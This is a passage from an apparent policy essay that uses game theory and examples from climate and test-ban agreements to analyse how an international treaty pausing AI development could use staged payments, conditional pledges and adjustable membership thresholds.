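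Game B is also harder to create among states than in a laboratory, because nobody can exclude outsiders from the benefits of a safer world. Treaty members have to withhold something else, such as trade. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that withholding trade can hurt cooperation as well as help it.

### Commitments in stages

Paying in stages can make an agreement easier to keep. Suppose that four of the five states have ratified the treaty with k = 4, but they now pay the 4.5 in three instalments of 1.5, and only members that pay all three count towards the threshold. After the first instalment, a member that leaves saves the remaining 3 but raises its own expected loss from disaster by 3.3, so it stays. After the second, it would save only 1.5 by leaving. Leaving is attractive only before the first instalment, so the treaty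 needs the release clause only for that stage.

This works because the remaining sacrifice shrinks over time while the danger from leaving does not. Building a sea wall fits this pattern. A halt to AI development fits it only if the halt has an end date, and even then members may become more tempted to leave as chips accumulate and methods improve. If the halt is open-ended, a member that has held back for three years must still make the full sacrifice in the fourth.

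Scher and colleagues propose a different kind of staging, which moves from transparency to restrictions. The early steps require little of states and mostly produce information about who can be trusted. The risk is that states stop there. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that few players joined a coalition with demanding terms, yet according to Gerber and colleagues, easier terms did not generally make the group better off. For AI, the undemanding early stages would therefore need to lead to the demanding ones automatically, on a fixed date or at a measured level of capability, with inspections working before the first demanding limit applies.

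### Pledges that states revise

The Paris Agreement relies on pledges that governments renew every five years and review in public. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this kind of review in their poker-chip game, which Inside Climate News describes in *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Review led players to set higher goals and promise more, but they contributed barely more than groups without it. In the same article, however, Nathaniel Keohane of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions argues that transparency was beginning to work as intended. The players were students, so the experiment could not capture the pressure from voters or courts that might make a government keep its pledge.

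Five years between pledges is too long for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls by a factor of 243 in five years. Renewing the pledges every year, or whenever a test detects a new capability, would suit the technology better. The pledges would also have to cover something inspectors can measure, such as the size of training runs.

Pledges might be more useful if they were conditional. Suppose four of the five states each promise to hold back for as long as at least three others do. Their promises have the same effect as a treaty with k = 4 and a release clause, but the states don't need to agree on a common text. Each promise is believable because, as explained earlier, no state would want to keep holding back alone if the others stopped. But one false report of cheating could cause restraint to collapse, so conditional pledges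 on AI need even better verification than a treaty without a release clause.

### Raising k as the technology spreads

Suppose the treaty has four members, and then the technology spreads so that the threshold becomes 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability. Four members are then too few one time in three, and each expects to lose 7.8, which is the 4.5 it gives up as a member plus an expected 3.3 from the treaty failing. The fifth state could remove this risk by joining, but it would give up 4.5 to avoid an expected loss of 3.3.

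A rule could raise k to 5 automatically and end the treaty if the fifth state refused to join. The fifth state would join if it believed this threat, but it may well doubt it, because the four members do better by carrying on at 7.8 than by letting the treaty lapse at 10, and so would look for a way around their own rule. Paying the fifth state is safer. It would need about 1.2 to join, or 0.3 from each member, and its restraint saves each member 3.3. But a state that expects such payments has a reason to acquire the dangerous capability first, so members might offer the payments to states that stay away from the technology altogether.

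For AI, a rule that changes k needs a measure of capability, and computing power, the obvious choice, works badly. A clause like Kyoto's, with its 55 percent threshold, would take effect if the United States alone joined. China has only about a tenth of the total, so the treaty could take effect without it unless the threshold were above 90 percent. But a threshold that high would also require states with roughly half of the computing power outside the two countries to join. It would be simpler to name the United States and China as required members, set a share for the rest, and hold regular reviews to add any state that comes close to the frontier.

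Someone must also have the authority to change the number. If every member has to approve an increase, any of them can block it. If a formula sets the number, governments have to accept the rule today without being able to foresee what it will require of them. The test-ban treaty is a cautionary example here too, because its members can propose amendments only after it enters into force. They therefore cannot use its amendment procedure to remove a country from the list of those that must ratify it first.
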